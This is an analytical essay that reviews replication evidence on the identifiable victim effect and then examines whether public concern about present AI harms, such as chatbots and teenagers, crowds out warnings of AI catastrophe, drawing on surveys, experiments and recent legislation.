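In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 tests of the effect and found a very small average correlation, 0.05, between identification and helping. If we picked one person who had read about an identified victim and one who had read about a statistical victim, the first would be more generous about 53% of the time. The effect was most reliable when the victim was a single photographed child who lived in poverty and was not to blame for it.

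Even a correlation of 0.05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect than one that finds nothing. The first experiment by Small and Loewenstein had about 38 people in each group, so a difference had to reach about 0.45 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a true difference of only 0.1 standard deviations. An experiment of that size would detect such a difference about 6% of the time, and when it did, it would overestimate the difference more than fourfold. If journals publish mostly significant results, the published average will be much too high.

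Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the 41 results with a method that adjusts for this bias. They estimated an average correlation of 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The three studies in the meta-analysis with the most statistical power had all found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants.

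Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment online with hypothetical donations. Identification explained none of the variation in what people offered, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, puts the upper end of the plausible range at 0.3%. Because people offered no more to Rokia than to statistical victims, there was no difference for a lesson about the effect to reduce.

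Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans. They asked people to imagine giving part of $5 towards an expensive drug that would save either one sick child or eight. Neither identifying the children nor changing their number made a significant difference to how much people offered, which averaged about $3. People offered somewhat less when the children were Russian, so they had noticed who the children were.

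Gilad Feldman co-wrote both of these replications, so they are not entirely independent, but other researchers have had similar results. In a signed review of another team's research plan, Feldman recalls coming to the subject "hoping to find a solid phenomenon" and changing position because of the evidence.

In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll report five studies with 7,996 participants. In one study, people were asked to help buy Christmas presents for 20 poor kindergarten children. Those who saw a picture of one of the children offered a hypothetical $64.20 on average, and those who saw no picture offered $72.64, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding a name and a story gave people stronger feelings but did not raise their offers. In a study about childhood cancer, people who read a personal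 letter from a child's parents offered less than people who read about the hospital's work. Västfjäll had earlier co-written research that did find that people respond more to identified victims.

Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, ran two real-money experiments with 3,671 participants in total. Participants could take 60 pence and leave 10 pence for a child in poverty, or take 50 pence and give the child 50 pence. One experiment varied whether the researchers had already picked the child, and the other varied whether participants saw the child's name, age and photograph. Between 91% and 93% of people chose the generous option in every version, so identification could hardly have raised the figure. Vu and colleagues think this is the most likely reason they found no effect.

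In other versions, participants did not know how much each option would give the child unless they pressed a button, which was free, and more than half never pressed it. In these versions, only about 60% made the generous choice when it cost them money. Identifying the child could therefore have increased giving a lot, but it again made no significant difference.

Field experiments avoid the artificial setting of the laboratory. Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, tested letters to 25,797 previous donors to a charity. The letter about one identified victim did not bring in significantly larger donations than the letter about a statistical one. Al-Ubaydli and Yeomans (2017), in *Do people donate more when they perceive a single beneficiary whom they know?*, asked for donations from volunteers and from people who benefited from volunteer work.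 The volunteers behaved roughly as the effect predicts, while the beneficiaries did the opposite.

### Why the results differ

| Experiments | Money | What the identified version added | Gifts to identified victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, students | Real | A recipient already drawn | 61% higher |
| Small and Loewenstein, Habitat for Humanity | Real | A family already chosen | 26% higher |
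| Kogut and Ritov, one child | Hypothetical and real | Name, age and picture | Considerably higher |
| Small and colleagues, without the lesson | Real | One girl's picture and story instead of statistics | 142% higher |
| Lesner and Rasmussen | Real | A letter about one victim | No significant difference |
| Vu and colleagues | Real | A child already picked, or a name and photograph | No significant difference |
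| Maier and colleagues | Hypothetical | One girl's picture and story instead of statistics | No significant difference |
| Majumder and colleagues | Hypothetical | Name, age and picture | No significant difference |
| Moche and colleagues | Hypothetical | A picture, a story or a letter | No higher, and once lower |

Several of the studies that found no effect used hypothetical money, and people may feel less when nothing is at stake. O'Connor, Lee and colleagues (2022) list many areas, including donations, where answers about imaginary situations have failed to predict what people do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kogut and Ritov found an effect with hypothetical money, while Vu and colleagues and Lesner and Rasmussen found none with real money. A large replication of the Rokia experiment with real donations would be more informative than another survey.

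The way researchers identify the victim doesn't explain the mixed results either. Small and Loewenstein found that people responded more when the victim had already been selected, even without any details about them, but Vu and colleagues did not. Photographs and stories have increased people's response in some studies but not in others.

Online samples can reveal moderate effects on giving, even though online participants might be less attentive than students on a campus. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) found several influences on giving, other than whether victims were identified, in an online sample of 1,403 Americans. People preferred charities that seemed to waste less, by 0.70 standard deviations, and preferred to help their own group, by 0.52. Lesner and Rasmussen sent their letters by post, so online inattention could not have affected their results.

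People may also have changed since 2005, perhaps because charities have shown them so many photographs of hungry children. Majumder and colleagues, who collected their data in 2019, doubt that the passage of time explains their result, but nobody can test this directly.

Different donors may also react in opposite ways. ERNOP (2026), a European network of researchers on philanthropy, summarises three experiments and a survey on abstract and concrete appeals. Abstract appeals increased generosity among people who put little weight on loyalty and more on impartiality. In two of the four studies, concrete appeals worked better with people who valued loyalty highly. An average effect near zero could hide both reactions, but knowing this would not help a charity or government that has to send everyone the same message.

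Small samples and selective publication seem to explain more of the pattern than any of these differences. There may still be a small effect for appeals like Rokia's. The effect remains well known, though much of the evidence for it has not held up. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can find what biases readers of the news, still defines it as "a far stronger emotional response and call to action". There is better evidence that identified victims provoke stronger emotion than that they lead people to act.

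Cases like Jessica McClure's, which drew $700,000 in donations, show that an identified victim can move people to give a great deal, but not that identified victims usually do. Hers was one of the most famous rescues of its time, and many children whose names and photographs appear on charity websites never attract such sums.

### What people do respond to

Jenni and Loewenstein tested four explanations of the effect in 1997. Identified victims may be more vivid. The harm to them is certain, while the harm to statistical victims is only probable. People usually judge their cases after the event, when it is easier to blame somebody. Identified victims also make up the whole group at risk, like everyone aboard a plane that has crashed. Only this last explanation, about proportions, received strong support.

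The tendency to favor projects that help a larger share of the people in need has held up well. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports ten studies with 9,187 participants. In one of them, people rated a medical project that could treat six patients. The average rating was 79 out of 100 when those six were the only patients who needed treatment, but 44 when 100 patients needed it.

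When people compared projects directly, they could still recognise that saving more lives is better. When different people rated each project, one that treated four out of four patients scored higher than one that treated six out of 100. But only 46% chose to treat the four when they had to choose between the two projects.

Erlandsson also found that people preferred saving fewer lives now to saving more lives later, but did not prefer saving fewer identified lives to saving more statistical ones. This fits Räsänen's suggestion that people may favour saving the trapped miner more because of timing than because of identification.

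The number of victims is a separate question. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, supports compassion fade, the tendency to help less as the group of victims grows. But the tendency may reverse when people can see several appeals side by side. Meier's *Compassion for all* found that appeals for larger groups raised more money on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where visitors see many projects at once. The appeals were not randomised, so those for larger groups may have differed in other ways.

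### From donations to warnings

A donor gives up money to help a stranger who is already in need. A warning involves two decisions, because somebody decides whether to speak and the listeners decide how to respond. The listeners are often protecting themselves, so their sympathy for a stranger may hardly matter.

The findings about proportions may be more relevant to warnings than the findings about identification. If people judge dangers by the share of a group that will die, the contaminant in case B will seem much less urgent than the danger in case A, even to people who care as much about statistical victims as identified ones. Reactions to case C are harder to predict, because the disaster would kill either everyone in the group or nobody.

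An official who compares the dangers in cases A and B side by side may be less prone to this mistake than a member of the public who hears about only one. If so, a safety agency has reason to assess many dangers together instead of reacting to each as it comes up. Adding human figures to a chart of the risk is unlikely to do as much. According to *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), earlier research on charts that represent data as people suggests at best a small effect on helping.

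In experiments by Vu and colleagues, more than half of the participants avoided free information about a child's hidden payoff, whether or not they knew who the child was. Companies face a similar problem, because an engineer who would feel bound to report a fault can avoid this by not running the test that would reveal it. If people at work behave as the participants did, a duty to warn will accomplish little without a duty to look for dangers.

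Identifying a person may affect blame differently from generosity. Small and Loewenstein reported in 2005 that people felt angrier at wrongdoers, and punished them more, when the wrongdoers were identified. Those experiments varied whether the wrongdoer was identified, so they don't directly show whether people blame a failure to warn more when its victims are identifiable.

People may well respond more to identified victims, because they usually judge a failure to warn after the harm has happened. By the time anybody blames the chemist in case B, the contaminant's victims have been identified and their families are grieving. In case C, there will most likely be nobody to make people ask who knew. People could therefore blame the same silence heavily in B and not at all in C, even if they care equally about identified and statistical victims.

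### An experiment on silence

Donation experiments cannot show whether people feel less bound to warn when a danger is diffuse. A direct test could give each participant $5 and tell them that other people, in a group of 100, may lose money unless somebody warns them. The participant could pay to send a message, and everyone who received it could protect their money by pressing a key. There would be four versions:

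- **Drawn:** The computer has already picked one person, who will lose $10.
- **Undrawn:** The computer will pick one person later, who will lose $10.
- **Separate:** Each of the 100 people faces an independent 1% risk of losing $10.
- **Shared:** There is a single 1% chance that all 100 people lose $10 each.

The expected loss is $10 in every version, and the message always goes to all 100 people, so the warning is equally useful and equally easy to send. If people were more willing to warn in Drawn than in Undrawn, that would show that identification itself matters to them. A difference between Undrawn and Separate would suggest that they care about whether anyone is certain to lose. Comparing Separate with Shared would show whether it matters to them that either everyone loses or no one does, as in many AI catastrophes.

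The price of the message should vary, perhaps from ten cents to $4, because philosophers disagree mostly about how much a person must give up to warn others. If the price were only ten cents, almost everyone might pay it, which would hide any difference. This may have happened in the study by Vu and colleagues.

Another group of participants could then judge somebody who had kept quiet, half before learning the outcome and half afterwards. If people blamed silence in Shared only when the group had lost its money, that would suggest they were judging the outcome more than the decision. Researchers would need almost 1,600 people in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions.

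### What the psychology can settle

The strength of the effect does not show whether giving priority to identified victims is right. Frick would rescue the trapped miner because the miner has much more at stake than any of the others, and this would be true even if the public gave the miner nothing. People also give more to their own group, but few philosophers think this shows that a foreign child's life matters less.

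Small and colleagues also note that the "bias" could lie in giving too much to identified victims or too little to everyone else. People who give $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to statistics are being inconsistent, but the figures do not show which amount is wrong.

The evidence matters where a moral argument relies on what people feel. Defenders and critics of the rule of rescue both assume that people feel a strong pull towards identified victims, but the larger experiments weaken the case that identification causes it. The trapped miner is also in danger now, faces near-certain death and is the only person at risk, and any of these could explain the pull.

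Erlandsson's comparisons come closer to moral judgements, because the participants could see both projects and how many lives each would save. They did not choose to save fewer identified lives over more statistical ones. This makes it harder to claim that common sense supports a rule that would let more statistical victims die.

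## Whether attention to present AI harms crowds out warnings of catastrophe

Someone who warns people about one danger can usually still warn them about another. That may be less true if people can attend to only a few dangers at once. Warning that AI could kill everyone might then leave teenagers less protected from chatbots, and reporting on one teenager's death might leave everyone less protected from a catastrophe. In either case, speaking up would harm people other than the speaker.

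The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk from AI (human extinction or a comparable disaster) draws concern away from AI's present harms. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes them as dismissing "fearmongering narratives" and comparing the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They also wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

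Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Scientific American* that year. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, summarise such critics as thinking that speculation about future systems diverts attention from demonstrable harms such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation.

Some people who fear extinction from AI make the reverse accusation, that attention to present harms distracts from preventing it. A reader's comment on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky complained that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" had derailed the effort to prevent it. Another reader worries that people who think bias is the real problem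 will draw money and talent away from research on controlling advanced AI. This reader adds that halting development would help with many present harms, while making today's systems fairer would not prevent a catastrophe. But a halt would not change the chatbots already on sale, so a parent worried about them has reason to want more than a halt.

The dispute is only partly a contest between identified and statistical victims. In August 2025 newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the lawsuit that followed. He is an identified victim, but no warning can help him now. A law on chatbots would protect the teenagers who would otherwise be harmed next. They are statistical victims, like the users in case B, and they compete for attention with the people in case C. Named victims matter here because their stories may draw attention to other people like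 them.

### What the critics would have to show

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the distraction argument into steps. Critics claim that talk of extinction has effects, such as more hype and investment, that distract from real harms. For each effect, one can ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

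It is doubtful that fear of extinction drove investment in AI. ChatGPT's success could have attracted the money, and the rapid development that followed could have made more people fear extinction. Hype and fear would then have grown together without the fear causing the hype. It is also unclear whether companies use extinction to draw attention away from present harms, since they have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

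Price objects to the *Nature* editorial for a different reason. Price thinks the editors overlooked that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials scorned the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100.

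Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Wrongly dismissing a danger of extinction is so much worse than wrongly worrying about it that dismissing it requires a very strong case. Price suggests the risk of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

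A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. But at the illustrative $10 million per statistical death, each person's claim to protection would be worth only $1, so an ex ante contractualist would not lower Price's bar just because more people were at risk. This hardly matters if the probability is much higher. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. Price notes that the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

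Price's rule gives people a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show that doing so takes no attention away from other problems. An emergency room that admits everyone with chest pain may keep somebody with a broken arm waiting. Price answers that regulation has to deal with both present and future risks, and that decisions made now may limit what people can do later. Whether warnings about one kind of risk crowd out warnings about the other depends on how people and institutions behave.

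### Does worry run out?

The usual explanation for crowding out is a "finite pool of worry". The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one threat worries them more, others worry them less. Early studies gave this idea some support. After the 2008 financial crisis, economic worries seemed to reduce concern about climate change in Britain and the United States. Among Argentine farmers, greater concern about the climate went with less concern about politics.

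COVID-19 allowed a harder test because it was a sudden, frightening threat that had little to do with the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, respondents thought climate change was as serious as before. The fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

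Attention, by contrast, fell. Evensen and colleagues also counted British tweets and found that the share mentioning "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% less climate content as the virus spread in the spring of 2020.

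Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, then tested worry and attention separately in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), using surveys, news articles and tweets from the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 took up more of people's attention and worry, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite even if worry is not.

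Studies of tweets give more support to Weber's original idea. According to *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022), days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths had fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) reports the same pattern in nearly 24 million tweets, although it weakened in 2021 and 2022. But if the most anxious users had switched to tweeting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would be calmer even if nobody had become less worried about the climate. Surveys that question the same people twice avoid this problem.

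Lost attention could still matter in the long run. A psychology experiment described in CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. A danger that nobody mentions for years might gradually seem less serious, and a survey 14 months later would be too early to detect that change.

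Competition may also depend on whether the threats seem related. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an earlier presentation by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), reported that when COVID-19 got more attention, climate change and terrorism got less, but the economy and unemployment got more. Present and catastrophic harms from AI involve the same technology and often the same companies, so a story about one might lead people to think about the other. The comparison is loose, though, because the pandemic caused unemployment, while a chatbot harming a teenager does not make a catastrophe more likely.

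Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, found that Ukrainians hit hardest by the war were more worried about the climate. In a telephone survey of 2,014 people from autumn 2023, 56% of those who said the war had completely changed their lives were highly concerned about climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the survey covered bad weather in the next three years, which is hardly a distant threat, and anxious people may give high answers to both questions.

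Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe an experiment with the opposite result. Europeans who read a message mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about the climate. People might therefore keep worrying about a danger but become less willing to spend public money on it, and people often issue warnings to obtain that money.

### Three experiments with headlines

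Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis directly in 2024, in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

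Participants then rated both kinds of risk. "Capability" is their rating of how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that this question mixed several things, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk, with P-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

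| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
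| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Ratings of immediate risks went up after people read about extinction in six of the seven estimates, although only the increase in Study 1 is statistically significant after adjustment. If people had a fixed amount of concern about AI, those ratings should have gone down.

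The exception is the rating of impact in Study 2. People who had just read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level. This could be a contrast effect, since a biased hiring decision may look minor next to human extinction. Study 3 had more participants and did not reproduce the decrease. Its P-value implies that the true effect there was between a decrease of about 0.2 points and an increase of about 0.4. Averaging the two estimates gives a decrease of about 0.15 points, so a small effect remains possible.

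*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that headlines about extinction clearly increased concern about immediate risks, at least as much as headlines about those risks did. The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Hoes herself is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

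The headlines also changed people's views of extinction only modestly. In Study 3, the increase of 0.31 on the ten-point scale is not significant after adjustment. Five headlines that barely alter one concern can't be expected to displace another, though years of news coverage might do more. Ratings also don't make people choose between dangers, since someone can give every danger a nine. Hoes and Gilardi came closer to requiring a choice when they asked people to rank the risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article's main results concern the ratings.

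The experiments included the groups needed to test whether reading about immediate risks made people less concerned about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi plot how each group in Study 3 rated existential risks, but they do not report an estimate of the difference between the immediate-risk group and the control group. Their stated conclusions are all about the distraction hypothesis. They have deposited their data in a public archive, so another researcher could calculate the reverse effect without running a new experiment.

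One result from the same study bears on this question indirectly. Even people who had read nothing thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. If these concerns compete, people already rate present harms well above existential ones, which makes it harder for talk of extinction to displace present harms and leaves more room for them to displace it.

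### Which messages people choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI risks people say would make them act. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, chosen at random, and asked which would make the person most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which least likely.

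Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that no experiment has shown that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

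Forced ranking cannot show that concern about jobs reduces concern about extinction. Each question asks people to pick one favourite message and one least favourite, so one message can only do better if others do worse. If one person would rate a message about jobs at nine out of ten and a message about extinction at eight, and another would rate them at nine and zero, both will always choose the jobs message over the extinction one. The method is useful for a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, but it does not reveal how much people care about the advertisements they reject, or whether seeing one changes their opinion of another.

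Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Differently worded warnings of extinction might also have done better.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation (which campaigns on AI risks), the communications agency Blue State, and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Their employers have an interest in finding messages that mobilise people, so they are not neutral on whether a public campaign is needed, though that does not make their results wrong. They take the danger of extinction seriously and want to use public concern about jobs and children to get policies that would also reduce that danger.

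Trippenbach and colleagues' search data are more relevant to crowding out than their ranking. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and the international summit at Bletchley Park that November. They rose sharply in late August 2025, when Adam Raine's death was widely reported. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose that month, though much less, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this rise to the same news. If attention to present victims simply crowded out concern about extinction, those searches should have fallen.

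Search data can't show what people were thinking when they searched, and other events in the same month may also affect searches. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search patterns are volatile and may not predict lasting political activity. But the opinion polls they review are consistent with that reading. Around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that figure has held steady while some polls show growing concern about job losses and deepfakes.

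Their own survey of five countries suggests that concern about present AI harms competes mainly with concern about other problems, such as war, rather than with concern about extinction. When about 2,000 people in each country ranked the problems facing society, AI of any kind came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

### Laws and money

Institutions may have less room than individuals to attend to both present harms and catastrophic risks. A legislature can hold only so many committee hearings, and a foundation that gives a million dollars to one group can't give the same money to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open who sets the political agenda, who gets funding and what regulators attend to.

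The Bletchley Park summit gives some support to the distraction hypothesis. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international and national bodies were already handling the wider harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more severe dangers.

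Publicity about extinction has not obviously reduced grants to groups that work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The group might have received more without that publicity, but the grant makes a collapse in support implausible.

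The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has since said it was wrong. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him distinguishing two concerns, the effect on individual opinions and the effect on the coalitions that lobby governments. He thinks neither concern has proved correct, and that since the executive order, people who focus on catastrophe and people who focus on present harms have often benefited from each other's work while refusing to work together.

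The same post suggests that work on present harms can weaken warnings of catastrophe politically. It argues that American officials who dislike campaigns against biased AI have come to distrust the word "safety" altogether, and so dismiss warnings of extinction before hearing them. This is one observer's impression, but if it is accurate, one warning could weaken another even if everyone had unlimited attention.

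A more direct conflict arose in Washington in June 2026. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over a package that would have blocked state regulation of AI for three years. In return, Congress would have passed the Kids Online Safety Act, rules on age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which targets unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Senator Marsha Blackburn was leading work on the text. Free speech groups objected.

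This trade would have passed laws about harms to children and performers in exchange for removing state laws about catastrophe. It is the clearest example of how concern for identifiable victims could displace protection against a risk spread across everyone. But the White House had told the states six months earlier that it opposed state regulation of AI, so sympathy for children did not create the opposition, though it made the offer harder to refuse. The trade might also have removed state laws that protect children from chatbots, which would have been a loss for people worried about present harms too.

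Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another proposal that combined the same subjects differently, a draft bill from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Miller's *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives had passed a bipartisan package on children's online safety by mid-July. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 26 October, when Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described the White House as still wanting to stop the states from regulating AI. This suggests that the exchange had not gone through, but the source is a small political website and does not explain why.

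States have passed laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks. California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI on 29 September 2025, about a month after the coverage of Raine's death. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise the alarm. Two weeks later the governor signed another, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York adopted safeguards for AI companions in 2025 and enacted its own law on advanced AI that December. Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy in 2025 and has since passed a law on advanced AI.

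The order of events in California is evidence against the idea that a named victim necessarily pushes catastrophe off the agenda. It is not decisive, because legislators had been working on the catastrophe bill for months before most people had heard of Raine. The two laws also cover the activities of different companies and competed for little except legislators' time.

*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that, in the same season, states were considering rules on how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Some earlier bills on bias had failed, but Levy reports that governors considered them too onerous for the industry. Campaigners who lost those bills have more reason to blame business lobbying than warnings of extinction.

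### How to tell displacement from coexistence

*From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of posts on LessWrong, found that discussion there moved towards tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, though most contributors still wrote about the whole range of dangers, including extinction. Neither the shift nor the continued discussion of extinction shows whether one concern crowded out the other. People might have written fewer warnings of extinction than they otherwise would have, or they might only have written more about everything else.

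An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people a limited budget. Each participant would read one of four texts: stories of named people whom AI has harmed, statistics on the same harms, warnings of catastrophe, or something unrelated. Each would then divide $5 among a charity that works on present harms, one that works on catastrophic risk, one unrelated to AI, and themselves.

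Suppose people who read the unrelated stories give 50 cents to each of the AI charities. If those who read about named victims give $1.50 to the charity for present harms and still give 50 cents to the one for catastrophic risk, the catastrophic-risk charity's share falls from a half to a quarter, but it receives the same amount. If they give it only 20 cents, the stories about victims have displaced 30 cents. Comparing the group that read warnings of catastrophe with the group that read unrelated stories would test the distraction hypothesis in the same way. Repeating the choice a month later would show whether any effect lasts that long.

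To see whether attention to present harms displaces catastrophe legislation, researchers could compare the progress of catastrophe bills in states where a local death involving a chatbot attracted heavy coverage with their progress in similar states that had no such case. If the bills stalled in the first group but not in the second, that would be evidence of displacement. So would records showing that a committee cancelled a hearing on one subject to make time for the other, or that negotiators gave up a rule on advanced AI to win one on children. California passed both kinds of law, which rules out complete displacement there, but its catastrophe law might have been stricter if present harms had drawn less attention.

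### Victims' stories as warnings

If people can become more concerned about several risks at once, someone who wants to warn of a catastrophe might use the stories of present victims instead of competing with them, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. They think public anger about a chatbot and a dead teenager could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophe. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental cause.

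They admit the plan could fail. Politicians might settle for age limits on chatbots, and the public might then lose interest. A victim's story usually suggests the remedy that would have saved that victim. Reporting dangerous users to the police, as OpenAI promised to do more readily after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, would do nothing about a system that causes harm no user intended.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants read about facial recognition errors, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons, either through one victim's story or through statistics. Every version increased concern, but the victims' stories increased it more than the statistics did, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

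Ward's team measured concern, not what people would give up, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict the large replications in which identified victims did not attract bigger donations. Statistics also raised concern, which is some evidence against the idea that most people can't engage with large dangers.

The most compelling story in the experiment was about somebody harmed by a nerve agent that AI had helped to design. Unlike the others, which came from news reports, it was set in the future and its victim was invented. A danger like the one in case C will most likely have no real victim to write about beforehand, so a writer who wants to make it vivid has to imagine one. Filmmakers did this for nuclear war in *The Day After* (1983), which Trippenbach and colleagues count among the films that roused the public. They think it worked because viewers already knew what had happened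 to Hiroshima and Nagasaki; AI has no comparable precedent.

An invented victim can make a danger easier to imagine, and readers may then mistakenly think the danger is more probable. A reader of the post about Ward's experiment points out that making people concerned is a poor goal unless they have also understood something true. The post suggests that the TV series *Chernobyl* may have made people too afraid of nuclear power. Someone with a duty to warn therefore has to say that the victim is imaginary and how likely the harm is, even if that makes the story less frightening.

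Raine's death is evidence of what a chatbot can do to one vulnerable person, but it is not by itself evidence that AI could kill everyone. It is relevant to that larger risk only through something the two dangers share, such as a company releasing a system before it understands how the system will behave. People who warn of catastrophe can point to this connection when they call for tests before release, which might protect both other teenagers and the wider public.
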